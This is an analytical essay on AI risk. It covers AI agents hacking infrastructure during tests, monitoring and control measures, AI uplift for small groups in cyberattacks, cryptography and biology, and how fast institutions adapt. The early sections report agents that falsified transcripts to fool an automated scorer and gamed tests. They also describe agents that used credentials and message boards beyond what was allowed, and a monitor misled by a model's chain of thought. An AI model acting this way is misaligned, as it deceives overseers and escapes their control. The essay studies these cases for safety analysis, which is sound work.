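The main reply to Archer and Suhendra is that harm does not depend on intent. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond their assigned task, and still judged the incidents serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Archer and Suhendra agree that AI systems pose risks, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Intent may matter more in court, because many crimes require a guilty state of mind. Australia has set up a task force to consider whether anyone committed a crime in the Medicare case.

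The incidents show that agents can choose their own methods, including some they had reason to think were forbidden, but there is much less evidence that they chose their own goals. In the closest case, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, though the group was still mostly trying to pass the test.

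### Malfunction, insider or enemy

Security staff have long experience of broken machines, disloyal employees and spies, and an AI agent might resemble any of them.

When a machine malfunctions, engineers find the fault, correct it and add a device that stops the machine safely next time. Several causes of the incidents were ordinary faults of this kind, such as an open internet connection and tests with no solution. Simple changes also helped. In OpenAI's later experiments, giving the model the instructions and software used in the company's commercial products made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Unlike a repaired machine, however, OpenAI's agents looked for another way around a fix within about a day, so fixing known faults one at a time is not enough.

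A human insider is an employee who misuses legitimate access. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings Bank with losses of £827 million. He could hide the losses because he also supervised the office that recorded his trades. OpenAI's agents likewise used a password the company had given them to set up their first message board. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

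Companies guard against insiders by giving each employee as little access as possible, requiring a second person's approval for risky actions and keeping records that the employee can't alter. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), recommended similar measures for AI agents. It advised organisations to require approval for higher-risk actions, log what agents do, watch for unauthorised behaviour and be able to halt an agent during a task.

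Some of these measures work less well on AI. Fear of prison or dismissal restrains many employees, but there is no reason to think it restrains an AI agent. Requiring a second employee's approval helps because two people seldom want to commit the same fraud, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents using OpenAI's unauthorised message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

An agent's chain of thought can also mislead an AI monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, apparently because the chain of thought had led it to treat everything as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Yet OpenAI found that monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It therefore seems sensible to check an agent's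 actions both with and without its chain of thought.

An enemy agent has a hostile goal from the beginning but behaves well until an opportunity comes. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union while running the section of British intelligence responsible for countering Soviet spies. If AI agents were like Philby, good behaviour in tests would be no reason to trust them. Companies would have to keep their monitoring methods secret from the models, and would not let one model supervise another without independent checks.

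None of the incidents shows an agent like that. Anthropic's models did not try to hide what they were doing, and OpenAI's agents discussed their deceptions openly in their chains of thought. Still, companies can use some of the same defences without believing that their models are hostile. OpenAI now builds several independent barriers around risky tests, assuming that an agent may get through any one of them. These barriers would be just as useful against human hackers who use AI. Treating every agent as an enemy would be excessive, because an agent with no access is of little use.

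### What would settle the question

To find out why an agent misbehaved, researchers can replay the incident, change one thing and see whether the agent acts differently. An agent that misunderstood its orders, for example, should stop once it learns that the target is off limits. Opus 4.7 mostly passed this test, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 did worse. It was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

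A model that mainly aims for a high score should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, as the late version of o3 did. A model with a hidden goal would instead pursue the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowered its score, and would behave worse when it believed nobody was watching. It is slightly concerning that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers said that no outside observer would see its answers. But those answers were inconsistent, so they are not necessarily evidence of a hidden goal.

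If Archer and Suhendra are right that language models cannot question their instructions, later models of the same type should keep making the same mistake. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that no agent could complete within the rules, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that training can reduce the problem, but it does not show that the newer models understand their instructions better.

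Simulations have a basic weakness as evidence. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was fake, so the results don't show how they would act against a target they believed to be real.

Real incidents avoid that problem but are difficult to interpret. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised action on the internet during a British government test, the UK AI Security Institute could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR, which independently evaluates AI models, wants companies to record all such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. For these investigations to explain anything, companies would have to keep the original transcripts and the exact model version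 so that outsiders could rerun the incident under different conditions.

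## Whether AI gives small groups the power to do harm that once took a state

An AI agent can be dangerous even when it obeys its user. A criminal who controls a few hundred such agents has something like a staff of programmers and researchers, which until recently only governments and large organisations could assemble. A handful of people might then do damage that used to take an intelligence service or an army.

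### Why mass harm has needed so many people

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, and the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands. Small groups with similar ambitions have mostly failed. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but they used a harmless vaccine strain and apparently infected nobody. Two years later they killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, far fewer than they had hoped.

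The need for expertise protects the public because experts are scarce and because most people acquire something to lose during the years that training takes. The need for many helpers also protects the public, because any of them may refuse, talk or make a mistake. Suppose each member of a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away. A plot of 10 people then has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret (0.99¹⁰), while a plot of 200 has about a 13 per cent chance.

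If AI agents replaced 190 of those people, the plotters would lose most of this handicap. An agent may also refuse, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse. Neither safeguard helps much once someone has downloaded the model's weights and trained it not to refuse.

### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

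In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government might close every physics department, but the expelled students would try to guess what the danger was, and scientists abroad would discover it anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing banned materials after a few cities had been destroyed.

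He uses the story to define a "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, with policing as limited as it is today, somebody would almost certainly use it to devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the people who would do this, even if they would suffer greatly for it, "the apocalyptic residual".

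Making a destructive technology easier to use can greatly increase the danger even if nobody becomes more malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could, or about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the skill and equipment, and this ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If a new technology gives one person in 100 the ability, the expected number rises a thousandfold, to eight. In reality, ability and motive may be related, so the increase could be larger or smaller.

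Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. His story does show that the world is safer partly because the uranium needed for a bomb happens to be hard to obtain. But the obstacle was the material rather than the knowledge, since scientists in many countries have understood the bomb's basic physics for decades. AI mainly supplies knowledge and mental labour, so it makes a weapon easy only if those are what attackers lack. This is largely true of hacking, partly true of biological weapons, and hardly true of nuclear weapons.

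### Measuring what AI adds

A chatbot that explains how explosives work may add nothing to what a library offers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk of deliberate misuse they add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method, which works for other models too:

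1. Specify who might attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low. That was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is out of date given the tests described below.

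Evaluators using this method can miss a large total change if they compare each new model only with the last one. Suppose every release makes a certain attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Evaluators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before language models existed.

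### Breaking into a simulated company

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* explains that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of the largest technology companies early access so they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model. The British minister Liz Kendall wrote to business leaders that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing.

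The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with about a 96 per cent chance of success at each step would finish three times in ten, and one with a 99 per cent chance would finish more than seven times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this effect helps to explain how models can go from usually failing to nearly always succeeding within months.

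This happened on AISI's next major test, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belonged to a fictional research company, which kept its corporate, management and research systems apart, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and ran security software on its computers. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI gave them only this goal.

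| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. A human security consultant can charge $168 for an hour's work or less.

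The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), so the test provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the network used no cloud services, which is now unusual. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring the network, whereas an alert security team might notice an intruder in 15 hours.

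In other ways, the test may understate the danger. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

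Results on real software show the same trend, but less dramatically. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real systems. Astra's success rate on tasks labelled hard was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Sol, and neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since Sol did slightly worse on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

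OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy looks a lot like the second criterion. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold.

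Getting into a network is only part of doing mass harm. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, but engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. An attacker with AI would still have to learn how a particular grid works and keep its operators from restoring power.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

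States used to be far ahead of everyone else at breaking codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and IBM knew of one powerful code-breaking method by 1974, about 15 years before academics published it.

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, fixing a program will not remove them, and users will have to switch to different algorithms. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027,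 several years earlier than they had planned.

The NSA called such discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

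Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an earlier, milder case. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and could still discard weak candidates for the new ones.

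Private companies have evidently gained an ability that once belonged mainly to intelligence agencies. But OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest technology companies in the world, and small groups don't have their unreleased models. Outsiders can't estimate what an attack would cost until they know which algorithms are weak. The danger would spread if someone stole the models or methods, or if others built comparable models before the public had switched away from the weak algorithms.

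### What attackers have done so far

In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some signatories sell security products or AI, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their word.

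In September the security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen some evidence of attackers using AI to write phishing messages, copy websites and run parts of an attack. He had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws, and guessed that attackers don't need them while so many known flaws remain unrepaired. If he is right, attacks through unknown flaws could quickly become more common once defenders repair the known ones or AI can handle a whole attack cheaply.

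In 2025, criminals used Claude for extortion and for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of them had little technical skill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. AI let that person commit a crime beyond their own ability, but gangs had committed the same kind of crime for years without AI.

### Dangerous biology

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but it takes physical work as well as knowledge. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI models were helping non-experts with laboratory work they previously could not have done. The announcement gave no participant numbers or effect sizes.

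Two controlled studies from early 2026 are more informative, and their results differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI were also tested on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

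*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that stand in for work with viruses. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

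The two results are consistent if AI is good at supplying knowledge but cannot easily replace hands-on practice. The laboratory trial doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because so few people finished the sequence that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, several generations behind the present ones, and a model that watches through a camera and corrects each mistake might help much more.

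Neither study tested whether a novice could cause an epidemic, which would take several further steps, and nobody could ethically run that experiment. They also leave out trained biologists, who may be the more serious case. They already have the manual skills, so even modest help with planning could matter more to them than a great deal of help would to a novice. Trained biologists are far rarer than novices, but Aum Shinrikyo recruited some people with scientific training.

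### Attack and repair

A model that can find flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the technology companies also argued in their open letter that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

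Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary who wrote the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*, avoided predicting in an interview with ChinaTalk whether attack or defence would win in the long run. He argued that whoever gets the new tools first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. A country that moves early can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It could also hide means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. Danzig expects both sides to keep improving this new kind of armament without either winning a final victory.

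Restricting Mythos Preview made use of this temporary advantage, which helps only if defenders use the time. Finding a flaw is often the quickest part of removing it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm spread through the same flaw to more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the fix, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm was built around an attack tool that had leaked from the NSA, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea for it.

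The NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws within hours. That will be easy for a company that runs everything in a modern cloud service, but a hospital may have a scanner whose maker no longer supplies updates, and a factory may not be able to restart its control system without stopping production. The centre advises taking equipment offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor it. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, told Sky News that he expects AI to expose this kind of old technology (Clarke, in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*).

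Large technology companies with strong security teams may therefore become safer while schools, hospitals and small firms become less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a precedent in which defenders gained more than attackers from automated tools, but it is most reassuring for organisations that can install fixes quickly.

Defence is slower still in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020 and designed vaccines within weeks. Britain approved the first in December, after unusually fast trials, and most of the world waited longer. AI may speed up design, but trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Governments can prepare some defences in advance, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and systems that detect new diseases early. These also work against natural epidemics.

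Danzig saw in the 1990s how easily officials put off such preparations. As under secretary of the navy, he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some members of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. Danzig had to bring in the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg to tell them this was a fantasy.

### A new kind of risk or a larger old one

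The internet had already given small groups some of a state's power. It let a teenager attack computers on another continent, and it let people who could not write a malicious program run one written by an expert. WannaCry showed that others could soon use a weapon developed by one of the world's most capable agencies.

Horne thinks AI continues this history. In the spring he said the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", so he did not yet consider AI a national security threat. By the time of the NCSC's annual review he was warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He still maintained that AI had produced no new way of attacking, but thought people could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a scale and pace once unimaginable (Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*).

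A change of degree can therefore be a security threat, but Horne's description omits the models' ability to adapt. A copied program works only against the weakness its author had in mind. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built new tools when the old ones failed. Until recently, anyone who wanted that had to hire a person, as governments and criminals have long done. But a hired hacker costs far more than $168, can work on only a few targets at once and may go to the police. For hacking, AI seems to be new in combining the reach of a copied program with much of the skill of a hired expert.

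AI more clearly gives small groups an expert's skill than a state's power. States also have patience, intelligence about their targets, people on the ground and protection from arrest. The evidence so far gives reason to expect a large increase in competent attacks, including some on hospitals and utilities. It gives much less reason to think that a few people could disable a whole country.

Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, is the better precedent in biology. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Previously, a virus could be obtained only from an infected person or a guarded freezer, and gene synthesis removed the protection this had given people. It did not lead to the attacks that many people feared, perhaps because the remaining work was difficult, or because few people capable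 of an attack wanted to carry one out.

If AI makes the remaining work easier, it will add to a danger that gene synthesis began, and screening DNA orders will help guard against both. Most people who want long stretches of DNA have to order them from a company, and many companies voluntarily check both the order and the customer. Bostrom would go further and let only a few closely monitored providers make DNA, which is much less intrusive than the worldwide surveillance he thinks would be needed if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Screening would become less effective if laboratories could all buy machines and make long stretches of DNA themselves, regardless of how good AI became at biology.

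## Whether AI moves too fast for institutions that coped before

Leading DNA manufacturers agreed on a common way to screen orders in 2009, seven years after scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence. As far as anyone knows, no attacker used the delay. Institutions that look competent in hindsight often had years like these to prepare, and AI might leave them less time.

AI capability, meaning what the best models can do, is changing at a different speed from adoption, which includes both how many people use the models and how far they reorganise their work around them. Laws, agencies and armed forces change at their own pace. AI moves too fast for an institution only if capability or adoption outpaces it in a way that does damage.

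### How quickly institutions responded before

| | Discovery or first version | Large-scale use | Laws and bodies created in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | December 1938 | August 1945, in war | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Internet | First message on its forerunner, ARPANET, 1969 | About half of American adults online, 2000 | Convention on Cybercrime, 2001; US Cyber Command, 2010 |
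| Large language models | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, from late 2022 | EU AI Act, 2024; California's SB 53, 2026 |

Legislators have acted faster on AI than they did on the internet, but AI changes while they are drafting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force more than three years after the proposal.

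Institutions can also act fast. Within weeks of the Morris worm in 1988, the US defence department set up an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, largely because states disagreed about who should give up what. How fast institutions act seems to depend at least as much on whether the parties agree as on the procedures they follow.

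### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person from seconds to days. The model completes nearly all the short ones and fails at most of the long ones. METR then fits a curve to the results to find the model's horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner than a person would, and it can't be relied on for every shorter task.

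The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to METR (2026), it had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

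California took just under two years to bring a law on frontier AI into effect. A state senator introduced the first bill in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and the milder SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 100, in two years. If a legislature began a bill today, when models can do 27-hour tasks, and took two years, models could do 2,700-hour tasks by the time it finished. That is about 16 months of full-time work for one person. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow elevenfold, to about 300 hours. What the law would have to cover therefore depends heavily on the doubling time.

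Growth on this scale has at least one precedent. The first hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima seven years earlier. States adapted partly because only a few could build hydrogen bombs, and because each test was visible and took months to prepare.

### Why the trend may not continue, or may not mean much

An exponential trend can last a long time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on computer chips keeps doubling, which held for more than 50 years. Chip components can be counted, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale on which every unit is the same size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,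 found an example of this problem in METR's data on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human completion times are also uncertain, and in the new set of tasks they are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, an error that large would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months. It would matter more if METR had used more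 skilled people to time the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

A more serious limit is that METR's main measure covers work that a computer can check. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on such work, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgement tasks too, since METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design and those of a year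 ago "clearly below" it.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam applied a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. After an adjustment in their favour, agents met it only on real tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated estimates three or four times as long.

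Even so, agents have improved quickly at real work. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, though at the pace METR currently reports it would have nearly quadrupled. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

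### Falling cost

Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, the price determines how soon other people can afford to do it too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to get 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

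Roodman and Bye calculate that this price decline is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century up to 1973. The comparison is rough because, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes, the computing figures stop in 2001 and the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold a year two years later.

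One reader of the study, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price comes from investors' money rather than better technology. This matters for predicting whether prices will keep falling, but it offers little protection against attackers, who pay the subsidised price too. Breaking into the British government's hardest test network cost a median of $168. Nobody has shown that the price of hacking is falling as fast as the price of exam answers, but if it did, the same attack would cost about $13 a year later.

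### Who uses AI, and for what

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its release, and has grown since. The internet took decades to reach that many people, but ChatGPT could spread so quickly only because its users were already online.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In autumn 2025, about one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Surveys that ask whether anyone in a company uses AI for anything give much higher figures, because they also count employees who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email.

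That employee is a real user but may work almost exactly as before. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed suited to chatbots, then matched the answers to official records. Chatbots saved their users about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and any effect on pay or hours was too small to detect. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so the savings are probably larger now. But the surveys show that most people in an occupation can use a technology without their work changing much, just as some factories installed electric motors but kept their old shafts and belts.

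AI companies are the best place to look for deep adoption, since their staff get the newest models first and know how to use them. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. In mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. The way they work has changed a great deal, but it is less clear whether it produces better science. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that measures of activity do not establish this. Work that an agent reports as finished can also contain mistakes that people then have to fix.

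Armed forces, too, have gained access to AI faster than they have changed. In December 2025 the Pentagon offered a commercial chatbot to about three million military and civilian staff. But in August 2023 it had promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years through its Replicator programme, and by the deadline it had received only hundreds. Ukraine and Russia have moved faster during their war, and both use drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot.

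### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

These delays would matter less if AI could improve itself without waiting for the rest of society. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not establish how much each generation of machines would add to the next, but there is now some evidence about the early stages of self-improvement.

Anthropic plans to guard its models more heavily against theft, and to monitor its own AI development more closely, once the models double the pace of its research. In August it said it did not believe they had done so, and it invited METR to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models' test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed about 80 per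 cent of the speed-up to AI (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*) and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). Naam also notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

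Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of this. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. But suppose the employees are right and research consists of tasks done one after another. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work 12-fold, research takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/12 of the time it did before. For research to go 1.9 times as fast overall, *p* has to be about 52 per cent. Even if AI did that half of the work instantly, research would go only about 2.1 times as fast. On these assumptions, an explosion requires AI to take over the other half as well, which probably includes choosing what to study and waiting for experiments.

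In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each question. The original authors graded the agent's two papers for overall quality, giving one a two out of six and the other a one, and rejected both.

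The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

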